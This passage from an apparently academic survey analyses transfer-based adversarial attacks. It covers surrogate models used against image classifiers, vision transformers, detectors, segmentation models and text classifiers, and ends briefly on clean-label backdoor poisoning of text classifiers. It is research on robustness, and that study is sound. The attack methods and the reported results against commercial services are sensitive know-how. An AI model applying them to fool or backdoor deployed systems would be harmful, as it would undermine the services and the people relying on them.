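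When the surrogate and target came from the same family, robust surrogates often produced weaker attacks on ordinary targets. Switching to a robust surrogate raised the target's accuracy from 33.9% to 39.5% for the ViT pair, from 8.5% to 12.0% for DenseNet-121 against DenseNet-201, and from 14.4% to 22.9% for EfficientNet-B0 against EfficientNet-B7. *Going Further* found the same trade-off with slight adversarial training. An attacker who knows the target's family may do better with an ordinary surrogate, but should otherwise prefer a robust one.

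These surrogates were much more than slightly robust. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 2/255 permits a change with a Euclidean length of about 3, which is 30 times the radius used for slight adversarial training on ImageNet. They still improved transfer to ordinary targets. Fenaux and colleagues, by contrast, found that defended CIFAR-10 surrogates did much worse than ordinary ones against undefended targets, but those surrogates were defended against changes four times as large per pixel. The useful amount of robustness may therefore be larger on ImageNet, and for dissimilar targets, than the CIFAR-10 experiments suggested.

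Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on features that other networks share. In their heatmaps for an ostrich, the robust DenseNet-121 responds to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one responds to feather texture and patches of background. This fits the robust-features explanation, but the evidence is only a few pictures. The strong transfer between robust models may also have a simpler cause in their shared training recipe. Awad and colleagues trained all of the robust CNNs the same way, which may have made them more alike, whereas the ordinary models came pretrained from a public collection.

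### Two methods that adapt to the architecture

Forward propagation refinement leaves a ViT's weights alone and changes its computations during the attack. The first change concerns the attention map, a table of weights that determine how much each patch of the image draws on every other patch. At a few chosen layers, the method multiplies each entry of the map $A$ by a random number and rescales each row so that it sums to 1:

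$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}(A\odot M), \qquad M_{ij}\sim U(1-d,\,1+d).$$

For the ViT-B surrogate $d$ is 25, so the multipliers range from −24 to 26. The second change blends each block's output $E_t$ at attack step $t$ with its outputs from earlier steps:

$$\hat E_t = 0.3\,\hat E_{t-1} + 0.8\,E_t .$$

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* attributes some of the benefit to vanishing gradients. Large multipliers push the new attention weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax is almost flat, so little gradient flows back through the attention map. Gradients that pass through the map may reflect features specific to the surrogate.

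That explanation is incomplete. A typical ViT-B input has 196 patches, so the average attention weight is about 0.005. Multiplying that by 26 gives only 0.13, which is too small for the softmax to push near 1. The method probably evens out attention, except where it was already concentrated on a few patches. An experiment in the paper also suggests that gradient blocking is not the main cause. Cutting off all gradients through the attention maps at the chosen layers raised the average success rate from 50.9% to 60.6%, but randomising those maps raised it to 80.3%.

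The complete method, with a ViT-B surrogate, averaged 83.8% against six CNNs, compared with 50.2% for the plain momentum attack. (The 84.3% that the paper's text gives for the six CNNs is its average over all twelve targets, six of which are transformers.)

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment*, retrain the surrogate instead. They fine-tune it for one epoch of SGD to resemble a second network, called the witness, which may have a different architecture. For each batch of training images, the procedure has three parts:

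1. Penalise the difference between the two networks' outputs for the whole image.
2. Divide the image into a grid, take the witness's most likely class for each cell, and train the surrogate to predict the same class there. If one network is a ViT, pool its patches to fit the CNN's grid.
3. Alter the images so that the surrogate's output moves away from the witness's, then apply the first two penalties to the altered images $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$.

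The total loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{whole}}(x)+0.2\,L_{\mathrm{grid}}(x)+0.02\big[L_{\mathrm{whole}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+0.02\,L_{\mathrm{grid}}(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big].$$

An earlier method, model alignment, uses only the first part. Chen and colleagues argue that this is insufficient for networks as different as a CNN and a ViT, which can produce similar outputs while responding to different parts of the image. They report that their method improved transfer from ResNet-50 to ViTs by 25.5% to 39.1% compared with model alignment.

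However, the two networks remained quite different. The average cosine similarity between their outputs on unmodified images rose from 0.05 to 0.14 with a ViT-B witness, and only from 0.035 to 0.045 with a Swin-B witness.

This method uses plain SGD as its optimiser, but it also replaces the training objective and needs a second trained network, so it isn't an SGD-only technique. An attacker who already has a ViT as a witness could also attack that ViT directly, so a fair baseline would attack the surrogate and the witness together.

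### Why rates from separate papers can't be compared

Gubri and colleagues report that LGV's success rate against a ViT is 2.4% at a perturbation radius of 2/255, 5.0% at 4/255 and 8.9% at 8/255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports 28.0% against a ViT at 16/255.

Those studies differ in more than the radius. Gubri and colleagues ran 50 attack steps and kept only images that every target classified correctly. The benchmark used ten steps, usually with momentum, and its formula counts any wrong answer as a success. The effect of this counting is clearest for the benchmark's adversarially trained target. Even the weakest attacks appear to fool this model about 40% of the time, yet most targeted attacks on it succeed less than 1% of the time. The model probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the images without any attack.

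Unequal computation is harder to spot. Many recent attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step, so ten steps of one attack can use many times as much computation as ten steps of another. Fine-tuning adds computation that the step count doesn't include. The benchmark paper recommends reporting all of this computation. It also warns that the standard ResNet weights in one popular software library have changed. The newer weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and make the model harder to fool, so two papers reporting attacks on ResNet-50 may have tested different models.

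An attack's settings also affect how well its examples transfer. Forward propagation refinement uses different layers and different values of its three parameters for each surrogate. These were the values that gave the best measured results, while competing attacks kept their default settings. An attacker who can't query the target could tune this way only against stand-in models, as Gubri and colleagues did.

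Differences like these can reverse a ranking. In its own paper, forward propagation refinement beat token gradient regularization, a method that removes extreme gradients inside the ViT, by 84.3% to 76.9%. In the benchmark, the averages were 62.1% and 61.7%. Both studies attacked a ViT at 16/255 with ten steps and momentum. The averages cover different targets, but the order also changed for similar ones. In the original paper, forward propagation refinement did better against small versions of Swin and of Visformer, a transformer with convolutional layers. In the benchmark, it did worse against both designs, though still better against VGG-16.

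Chen and colleagues warn that model alignment can reduce transfer between architectures, but in the benchmark it raised the success rate of ResNet-50's adversarial examples against the ViT from 14.5% to 38.4%. Its strength as a baseline evidently varies between studies, so the advantage of spatial alignment over it may vary too.

### Rankings under one protocol

The benchmark avoids some of these problems by testing about a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 images and 13 models. The table below covers several methods that change the surrogate's weights, along with a plain momentum attack and the best input-space attack. The averages are calculated from the published rates. They exclude the five defended targets, as well as ResNet-50, because most of these attacks used it as their surrogate.

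| Method | What it changes | Three CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | Nothing in the surrogate | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| LGV | Weights, using SGD alone | 91.2% | 44.6% |
| Dark surrogate model | Trains on another network's outputs, with CutMix | 88.1% | 45.4% |
| Model alignment | Fine-tunes towards a witness | 90.6% | 59.2% |
| Li and colleagues' Bayesian attack | Fine-tunes, then samples weights | 98.6% | 71.0% |
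| Adversarial weight tuning | Adjusts weights during the attack | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Distribution-relevant attack | Fine-tunes the input gradients | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Operator perturbation (OPS) | Transforms the input, with random perturbations | 98.7% | 94.8% |

LGV and the Bayesian attack may have had an advantage in the benchmark, because its caption lists four CNN surrogates for them, although both methods normally start from one network.

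An attack's success against CNNs does not reliably predict its success against transformers. LGV, the dark surrogate model, model alignment and adversarial weight tuning had average success rates of 88% to 92% on the CNNs, but 45% to 75% on the transformers. A study that tested only CNNs would have found the four methods about equally effective.

LGV's success rate also varied among the four transformers. It fooled the plain ViT 28.0% of the time and PiT, which adds pooling layers, 35.8%, but it fooled Swin 55.9% of the time and Visformer 58.8%. Swin's local windows and Visformer's convolutional layers make these two networks more like CNNs. The choice of transformer can therefore affect a study's results as much as the decision to test one.

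The benchmark suggests that attacks can transfer between families without architecture-specific methods. The distribution-relevant attack fine-tunes a surrogate so that its input gradients point toward making an image more or less typical of its class. This objective doesn't refer to convolution or attention. From a ResNet-50, the attack averaged 84.3% against PiT, Visformer and Swin. Forward propagation refinement averaged 64.2% against the same three from a ViT, even though its surrogate was a transformer like the targets. Only one ViT-specific attack in the benchmark did better than the distribution-relevant attack against these three, averaging 85.8%.

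LGV, which relies on SGD alone, averaged only 50.2% against those three transformers. The methods well ahead of it either add to the training objective or adjust the weights during the attack. Of the weight-space techniques tested from CNN surrogates, those with the fewest requirements seem to lose the most effectiveness when the target is a transformer. Input-space methods don't necessarily share this weakness, as OPS shows.

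The benchmark has no untargeted results for early stopping, SWA or SAM, but it includes a targeted attack that combines sharpness-aware training, weight rescaling and self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own outputs. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this attack produced the chosen label 82.2% of the time on VGG-16, 66.8% on Inception v3, 41.8% on Swin and 18.3% on the ViT. The two transformers were therefore harder to fool than the two convolutional networks, even with a surrogate built partly with SAM.

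### Training the transformer surrogate

In the dissertation, Gubri asked whether these training techniques would work on ViT surrogates. *Going Further* trained only ResNet surrogates, and the benchmark ran LGV only on CNNs, so their results can't answer this question.

Indirect evidence suggests that a ViT's training strongly affects how well its adversarial examples transfer to CNNs. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* tested ViT-B and DeiT-B, which are essentially the same network trained in different ways. With the plain momentum attack, ViT-B averaged 50.2% against the six CNNs and DeiT-B averaged 66.8%. The difference of nearly 17 points is about half of what forward propagation refinement added to ViT-B. The comparison wasn't designed to isolate the effect of training, and the two training recipes differ in several ways,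 so it doesn't show which part helped.

Adversarial examples from the robust ViT-Tiny surrogate in *Defense That Attacks* also transferred about seven points better to ordinary CNNs than those from the ordinary ViT-Tiny, but they transferred worse to ViT-B/16. Changing a ViT's training can therefore help or hurt transfer depending on the target, as it can for a CNN.

The SGD-only techniques would need some adapting for a ViT. Awad and colleagues found that their CNN recipe reduced the accuracy of ViTs, which they attribute to SGD being a poor fit for transformers. They trained the CNNs using SGD with an initial learning rate of 0.1 that fell in steps, and the ViTs using Adam with a peak rate of 0.001 that declined smoothly over 300 epochs. LGV's rate of 0.05 has no direct counterpart for Adam, so an attacker would have to search for a new rate using stand-in targets, preferably both CNNs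 and ViTs.

SWA and SAM should be easier to adapt. SWA averages saved weights, which works with any optimiser, and Adam can use the gradient SAM computes at the shifted weights just as SGD does. SAM's neighbourhood size would still need retuning, because Gubri and colleagues chose their large value using ResNet-50 surrogates.

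## From image classification to object detection and segmentation

Tests on vision transformers measure transfer to a different architecture on the same task. Object detection and segmentation are different tasks, but their models still take images as input, so an attacker can make the same small changes to pixels. Many of these models also contain a network that began as a classifier, and transfer between tasks depends heavily on how much of that network the surrogate and target share.

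### Boxes, masks and scores

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel, for example as road, car or sky. Instance segmentation outlines each object separately. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) lists three common goals for attacks on detectors: removing detections, changing their labels and adding objects that aren't there.

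An attack might hide two cars in a street and leave five others, so counting "fooled" images doesn't work well. Researchers instead measure how accurate the target remains on attacked images, and a lower score means better transfer. The usual scores rely on intersection over union (IoU), which compares a predicted region $P$ with the true region $T$:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P\cap T|}{|P\cup T|}.$$

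Two 10-by-10-pixel boxes offset horizontally by 5 pixels share 50 of the 150 pixels they cover, so their intersection over union (IoU) is one third. The usual score for semantic segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU), the average over all classes of the IoU between the predicted and true regions.

A detected box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with a real object's box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is drawn by varying the confidence threshold. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this area over classes, and often over several IoU thresholds.

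Neither score means much without the target's score on clean images. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's "success rate" as the number of mIoU points the target loses, so an attack that makes every prediction wrong on a model with a clean mIoU of 53 has a success rate of only 53%.

### Why a classifier's loss is the wrong loss

A classifier's loss depends on one label for the whole image. A detector's loss adds the errors in its boxes' labels and positions, and a segmentation model's loss averages the error over all pixels. A perturbation that makes a classifier mistake a dog for a wolf doesn't necessarily move or remove a detector's box around the dog.

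The first-order result from the theory of transfer still applies, but the gradients now come from different losses. They may still align if the two models share a backbone, the large network that extracts features from the image before a smaller "head" performs the task. Let $J$ be the derivative of the backbone's features with respect to the input, and let $u$ and $v$ be the gradients of the two losses with respect to those features. Then

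$$g_s = J^\top u, \qquad g_t = J^\top v .$$

If the features respond strongly to only a few kinds of change in the image, both gradients point mostly along those few directions, even when $u$ and $v$ have little in common. The gradients could still have opposite signs, in which case raising the classifier's loss lowers the detector's. An attacker can avoid this problem by disrupting the features directly, without using either loss.

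### Dispersion reduction

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, used ordinary pretrained classifiers to create adversarial examples that transfer to object detection and segmentation models. Their attack repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to lower the standard deviation of the activations at a middle layer of the classifier, while keeping the image within the permitted radius. Lu and colleagues compare this to reducing a photograph's contrast until the objects in it are hard to make out. The attacker needs neither labels nor knowledge of the target's task.

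They justify it with a simplified model in which an output is a weighted sum of activations, $y = w^\top a$. A small step of size $\alpha$ that lowers the standard deviation changes the output, up to a constant, by

$$\Delta y \approx -\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)} .$$

Reducing the spread of the activations lowers an output's score whenever the activations match the pattern of that output's weights. The argument is more convincing for detectors than for classifiers. Suppose the activations are (0, 2, 4), the correct class has weights (0, 1, 2) and a rival has (2, 1, 0). Their scores are 10 and 2. Halving the spread gives activations of (1, 2, 3) and scores of 8 and 4, so a classifier still picks the right class. But a detector that reports an object only when the score exceeds 9 would now miss it. In Lu and colleagues' examples, the attack did make objects disappear from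 the detector's output.

The surrogates were VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-152, and the targets were five detectors and two segmentation models. With a radius of 16/255 and 1,000 images each from COCO and PASCAL VOC, dispersion reduction left an average mAP of 12.8 and an average mIoU of 20.0, compared with 16.7 and 25.9 for the best competing attacks. Lu and colleagues reported no clean scores for these datasets. On ImageNet photographs, they treated each target's predictions on the clean images as correct, so its starting score was 100. The attack reduced this to 7.4 for detection and 16.9 for segmentation.

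These averages exaggerate the advantage of dispersion reduction, because it always ran for 100 steps, while the averages for its competitors combine runs of 20 and 100 steps. The published results for the 100-step runs alone give 14.7 for the best competitor in detection and about 23 in segmentation, which cuts the lead roughly in half.

The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. Plain PGD run for 100 steps with VGG16 as the surrogate reduced average mAP to 13.5, while dispersion reduction with Inception v3 reduced it only to 17.5. Using a surrogate from the target's own family helped little. Against Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, dispersion reduction lowered mAP on COCO to 2.3 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and to 2.5 with VGG16.

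Lu and colleagues also attacked Google's commercial vision service, using 100 images for each task and treating the service's outputs on clean images as correct. Examples made on VGG16 reduced accuracy to 23% for image labels, 35% for the explicit-content filter and 4.1% for word recognition, and reduced object-detection mAP to 32.9. A momentum attack using the same surrogate reduced these scores less, to 41%, 62%, 15.9% and 42.6 respectively. These results are from 2019 and provide little evidence about the service's current models.

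Some attacks designed for classifiers do less damage to detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) extended adversarial patches from classification to detection. These patches change a small area of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel can change. On COCO, the patches alone reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP only from 36.9 to 33.6.

### Transfer between segmentation models

Early evidence suggested that segmentation models were hard to attack through a surrogate. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) reports that attacks transferred poorly even among three networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. However, these attacks were targeted, and targeted attacks also transfer poorly between classifiers.

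*Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports much better results with untargeted attacks at a radius of 0.03, just under 8/255. The surrogate was PSPNet, a segmentation design, with a ResNet-50 backbone. On PASCAL VOC, its adversarial examples reduced the mIoU of DeepLabv3, a different design with the same backbone, from 78.2 to 6.6, but that of a PSPNet with the deeper ResNet-101 backbone only from 79.1 to 37.1. Changing the backbone therefore reduced transfer much more than changing the rest of the design.

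The best number of attack steps also depended on the backbone. Examples from surrogates with ResNet backbones began to overfit after about five steps, while those from a surrogate with a VGG16 backbone showed no overfitting after 10,000. Gu and colleagues report the step count that worked best on the targets, but an attacker who can't query the target would have trouble finding it.

Image size was another obstacle. An attack on the VGG16-based model reduced its mIoU to 1.0 at the original image size, but the same model scored 50.7 when it processed the attacked image at half size. Gu and colleagues addressed this with dynamic scaling, an input-space technique that randomly resizes the image at every step. The true mask must be resized with it, an adjustment that classification doesn't need. Dynamic scaling reduced the mIoU of PSPNet with ResNet-101 to 16.1, compared with 37.1 before, and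 also prevented the overfitting. It had little effect on an adversarially trained PSPNet, reducing mIoU from 73.5 to 64.4 at best.

Song and colleagues' newer attack computes each gradient from random rectangles of the image, with the rest blacked out, to disrupt the context that segmentation models rely on. They tested 12 combinations of design and backbone at a radius of 8/255. Against PSPNet with ResNet-50, which scored 71.5 on clean VOC images, surrogates of another design, FCN, left these scores:

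| Backbone of the FCN surrogate | Target's mIoU after the attack |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | 28.4 |

Song and colleagues write that the choice of surrogate has little impact. Their results support this for the segmentation design but not for the backbone.

### Detectors and segmenters on the same road

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested transfer between tasks directly. They attacked six detectors and five instance segmentation models with 40 steps of PGD at 16/255, and tested each set of examples on all eleven. The images were 1,000 driving scenes. These are the results with Faster R-CNN and a ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate:

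| Target | Task | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| RetinaNet | Detection | PVT, a transformer | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin-T, a transformer | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin-T, a transformer | 21.0 | 9.4 |

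The attack removed about 92% of the target's mAP in both object detection and segmentation when the target and surrogate shared a backbone. A target with a transformer backbone lost only about half its mAP, even when the rest of the detector matched the surrogate.

A shared backbone doesn't always make adversarial examples transfer well. Examples made on Mask2Former with Swin-T lowered the score of Faster R-CNN with Swin-T only from 31.8 to 22.4. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) reports that attacks built on surrogates leave DETR-R50, a detector that combines a ResNet-50 with a transformer, largely intact. The detector isn't especially robust, since a direct attack reduced its mAP from 42.1 to 0.97.

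Transfer between unrelated detectors can be very weak. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), an attack made with ten steps of PGD at 16/255 on a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone lowered the score of a detector with a MobileNet backbone only from 53.7 to 45.0. Transfer also depends on which detector the attack was made on. *AdvSerial* (2026), which used patches to hide pedestrians, reports success rates of about 74% from a transformer detector to YOLO, a family of fast CNN detectors, but 16% to 62% from YOLO to the transformer.

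Even an attack that transfers well can cause different errors in the surrogate and the target. The examples crafted on Faster R-CNN made it report many more nonexistent riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did. Chen and colleagues use such disagreements to detect attacks. They optimised each attack against a single model, so their results don't show how well the defence would work against an attack optimised against both.

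### Shared architecture or shared weights

Training a detector usually starts from the published weights of a classifier. Two models with a ResNet-50 backbone may therefore have similar weights as well as the same architecture, and the comparisons above can't separate the effects of weights and architecture on transfer.

*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It studies 18 general-purpose encoders, which are large vision transformers that supply features for many tasks. Like dispersion reduction, its attack needs no task loss. The attack minimizes the cosine similarity between the features of the original and perturbed images, after subtracting the average features of a set of images, within a perturbation radius of 8/255.

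When a classifier and a segmentation model shared one frozen DINOv2 encoder, the attack reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and segmentation mIoU from 81.4 to 11.6. Ordinary attacks also transferred between the tasks, but unequally. An attack on the classifier reduced mIoU to 19.8, while an attack on the segmentation model reduced classification accuracy to 40.6%.

Attacks rarely transferred between different encoders, and there was no clear pattern to when they did. This was true even of encoders with the same ViT-B/16 architecture but different pretraining, so a shared architecture alone was not enough. Fine-tuning results also suggest this. When Pulfer and colleagues adapted DINOv2 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them, an attack on the public encoder still reduced accuracy to 10.4%. After they retrained all the weights,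 accuracy under the same attack was 92.4%. They tested this only on classification.

Larger perturbations might transfer between encoders more often than those Pulfer and colleagues tested. They limited the average distortion as well as the maximum, so a typical change was about 2.5 intensity levels out of 255, whereas Lu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16. Full retraining doesn't always stop transfer. Chen and colleagues' models had all been fine-tuned on driving images, and attacks still transferred easily between those with the same ResNet backbone. The shared training data may have kept these models similar.

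### The missing experiment on surrogate training

None of these studies tested whether LGV, SWA, early stopping, SAM or slight adversarial training produces a better surrogate for attacking detectors or segmentation models. A literature search found no other study that did.

Pulfer and colleagues come closest, because their encoders include networks that share an architecture but had different kinds of pretraining. However, they used those encoders as both surrogates and targets, and the pretraining differed in its objective, not just in how the optimiser ran.

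The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the ResNet-50 surrogates from the classification studies already exist in ordinary, LGV and SAM versions. An attacker could use them to attack detectors with and without a ResNet backbone. The choice of attack would matter, because dispersion reduction uses the surrogate only up to a middle layer and so would lose any benefit that better training brings to the later layers.

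## Text classifiers

An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they can a pixel, so to attack a text classifier they must choose which words to replace and what to replace them with.

### From a gradient to a word

A text model represents each word as a vector of numbers, called its embedding. An attacker can score a swap from $v$ to $v'$ with the first-order estimate introduced earlier, using the loss gradient $g$ at $v$:

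$$\mathrm{score}(v\to v') = (v'-v)^\top g .$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this score to attack a classifier that reads text character by character. One forward and one backward pass score every possible replacement at every position, whereas testing each replacement directly would take a separate forward pass. To make several changes, it used a beam search that kept the ten most promising altered texts after each change.

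On AG News, a collection of short news articles in four categories, the attack made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of texts with at least 90% confidence. The altered characters lowered people's median accuracy only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Swapping whole words is harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" raises the loss but also changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common words such as "the". With one or two swaps, they then fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. In one of these, they replaced "good" with "terrific" in a negative film review.

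TextFooler, an attack by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, doesn't use gradients. It needs only the model's output probabilities:

1. Delete each word in turn, and rank the words by how much the deletion lowers the probability of the true label.
2. Starting with the most important word, collect up to 50 likely synonyms.
3. Discard any with a different part of speech, and any that change the meaning of the sentence too much according to a separate language model.
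4. If a remaining synonym changes the predicted label, use the one that best preserves the meaning. Otherwise, use the one that most lowers the probability of the true label, and move on to the next word.

TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News. It changed 22% of the words and needed an average of 357 queries per text. In a transfer attack, the attacker sends these queries to the surrogate, so they require only computation.

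### How several sets of weights could change the choice

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the current word has the embedding (1, 0) and the permitted replacements are A at (0, 1) and B at (2, 1). Moving to A changes the embedding by (−1, 1), and moving to B changes it by (1, 1). If the surrogate's gradient is (−0.5, 1), A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, so the attacker picks A.

A second set of weights, saved from the same training run, might have the gradient (1.5, 0.5). The average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.75), which gives A a score of 0.25 and B a score of 1.25, so the attacker now picks B. If A scored well before only because of a quirk in the first set of weights, B is more likely to fool the target.

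Averaging doesn't always change the choice. With a second gradient of (0.4, 0.5), the attacker would still choose A, by 0.8 to 0.7, and produce the same text. The gradient-sign attack on images has a similar threshold at each pixel, but it involves hundreds of thousands of these choices at every step. A short review may allow only three or four swaps, so a modest improvement in the surrogate's gradients could easily make no difference to a given text.

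### Which differences between models block transfer

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) measured transfer between 63 models on AG News and on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews. Sixty of the models were CNNs or LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and carries a memory from one word to the next. Some of the LSTMs read in both directions. The other three models were BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT.

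Yuan and colleagues varied four factors one at a time: architecture, tokenisation (whether the model reads words, parts of words or characters), the source of the word embeddings, and capacity (the number of layers). They used two attacks, one that swaps words greedily and one that evolves a population of altered texts. They attacked 1,000 texts on each surrogate and tested 500 of the successful examples on the target. The baseline was the transfer rate between two models of the target's design trained from different random starting weights. The table gives the average drop in transfer rate from this baseline, in percentage points.

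| Factor that differs | AG News, greedy | MR, greedy | AG News, evolutionary | MR, evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capacity | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The ranking is the same in all four columns, but the size of the effects depends heavily on the attack. With the evolutionary attack, even a different tokenisation lowered the figure by less than five points.

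One of the study's examples suggests why tokenisation matters. Yuan and colleagues replaced "Storage" in a headline with eight possible synonyms. Five of them, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had identical effects on any given word-level model, probably because none of the five was in the models' vocabulary and each became the same "unknown word" symbol. An attack can exploit this in any model with a similar vocabulary, but a character-level model still processes the individual letters.

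A tokenisation mismatch between surrogate and target is an obstacle to transfer with no close counterpart in the image experiments, where both models receive the same grid of pixels. Training the surrogate differently can't remove it, because the attacker has to choose the tokenisation before training begins.

### An attack from word counts alone

Some of the transfer between text models comes from the training data. In the film reviews, "brilliant" is more strongly associated with positive labels, while "brainy", a listed synonym, is associated with negative ones. Models trained on those reviews can all learn these accidental associations.

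Yuan and colleagues tested this by deriving two sets of general replacement rules. The first came from the outputs of six models attacked together. The second came from pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word occurs with a label to how often it would by chance, so it requires no neural network. They applied both sets to texts without querying the target models, changing up to 30% of the words.

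On MR, the rules from word counts fooled the 63 models 79.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the rules from the ensemble. On AG News, the rates were 39.6% and 69.0%. The ensemble's rules transferred better, especially on AG News, but the word-count result on MR shows that a high transfer rate on text isn't in itself evidence of a good surrogate. A study of surrogate training should therefore include the word-count attack as a baseline.

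Transfer also depends on the task. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reports that its adversarial examples transferred better in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, than in text classification. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues optimised short sequences of words that cause a chosen prediction when added to any text, and found that these sequences transferred to other models on every task studied.

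### Choosing an ensemble

Yuan and colleagues also searched for small groups of surrogates that transfer well together. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly merges the best groups found so far, draws new groups from the merged sets and occasionally replaces a member. It scored each group $S$ by

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\;\max_{s\in S,\,s\neq t}\;\min_{a}\; r(s,t,a),$$

where $r(s,t,a)$ is the transfer rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$ with attack $a$, and $T$ is the pool of models. Each target counts according to the group's best surrogate against it, using the less successful of the two attacks. A group therefore scores well if its members cover different targets, even if no member is good against all of them.

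Attacks on a group of models averaged the members' outputs before choosing each word. In most cases, adversarial examples from the algorithm's groups transferred better than those from groups picked by a senior researcher, though adding models beyond six brought smaller gains. The group of six for the greedy attack on AG News contained three LSTMs, two CNNs and RoBERTa, with several kinds of embedding. Some groups exceeded the baseline transfer rate between two copies of the same design.

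That comparison probably overstates the algorithm's success, because the target models came from the same pool that had guided the search. A fairer test, on natural language inference, applied the replacement rules to three models outside the pool. The rules fooled these models 68% to 74% of the time without queries, about as often as TextFooler did with roughly 24 queries per text.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, instead used a fixed group of four surrogates and varied how much each one counted. These "weights" are the shares given to each model's output, not the weights inside a network. The attack works as follows:

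1. Generate many random sets of shares and select four that differ from one another.
2. For each set, rank the words by deletion, as TextFooler does, and replace them with synonyms until the text exceeds the permitted amount of change.
3. Restore the least useful changes until the text is back within the limit. Repeat the replacing and restoring ten times, which gives up to 40 candidates over the four sets.
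4. Rank the candidates by how well they and their close neighbours fool the surrogates, and try the best ten on the target.

Step 1 uses a determinantal point process, a method for selecting varied items. It arranges the sets of shares as the rows of a matrix $W$, computes $K = WW^\top$ and favours subsets whose submatrix of $K$ has a large determinant. For example, with two surrogates, the shares (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while the more similar (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.01.

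Liu and colleagues tested 500 texts from each of four datasets. They attacked BERT, an LSTM and TextCNN (a convolutional text model), each time using the other two together with ALBERT and RoBERTa as surrogates. Yelp and IMDB contain longer reviews. The average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues.

| Dataset | Average length in words | BERT | LSTM | TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 70.2% | 78.5% | 75.9% |
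| AG News | 43 | 58.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| Yelp | 152 | 93.0% | 93.6% | 82.9% |
| IMDB | 215 | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% |

In the same study, Yuan and colleagues' replacement rules fooled BERT 22.4% to 42.7% of the time. The new attack also fooled commercial sentiment classifiers, succeeding on 64.1% of Yelp reviews against Alibaba's and 75.3% against Google's.

An attack counts as successful in the table if any of its ten candidates fools the target, so an attacker with a single attempt should expect lower rates. If each candidate had an independent 20% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time. The real advantage of having ten candidates is smaller, because candidates for the same text resemble one another. The longest texts were the easiest to attack, probably because they allow more replacements.

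Replacing the diverse shares with random ones lowered the rate against BERT only slightly, from 58.8% to 57.3% on AG News and from 93.0% to 89.7% on Yelp. (The paper's comparison lists 99.1% for the full attack on Yelp, which conflicts with its main results.) Most of the improvement over earlier attacks therefore seems to come from the search for words.

### LSTM or transformer surrogates

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) found that LSTM surrogates generally did worse than transformer surrogates against transformer targets. It studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a trigger in the target's training data, and it uses the surrogate only to help choose which training texts receive the trigger. The best choices were texts for which the surrogate gave the lowest probability to the true label,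 because a model trained on them is more likely to rely on the trigger.

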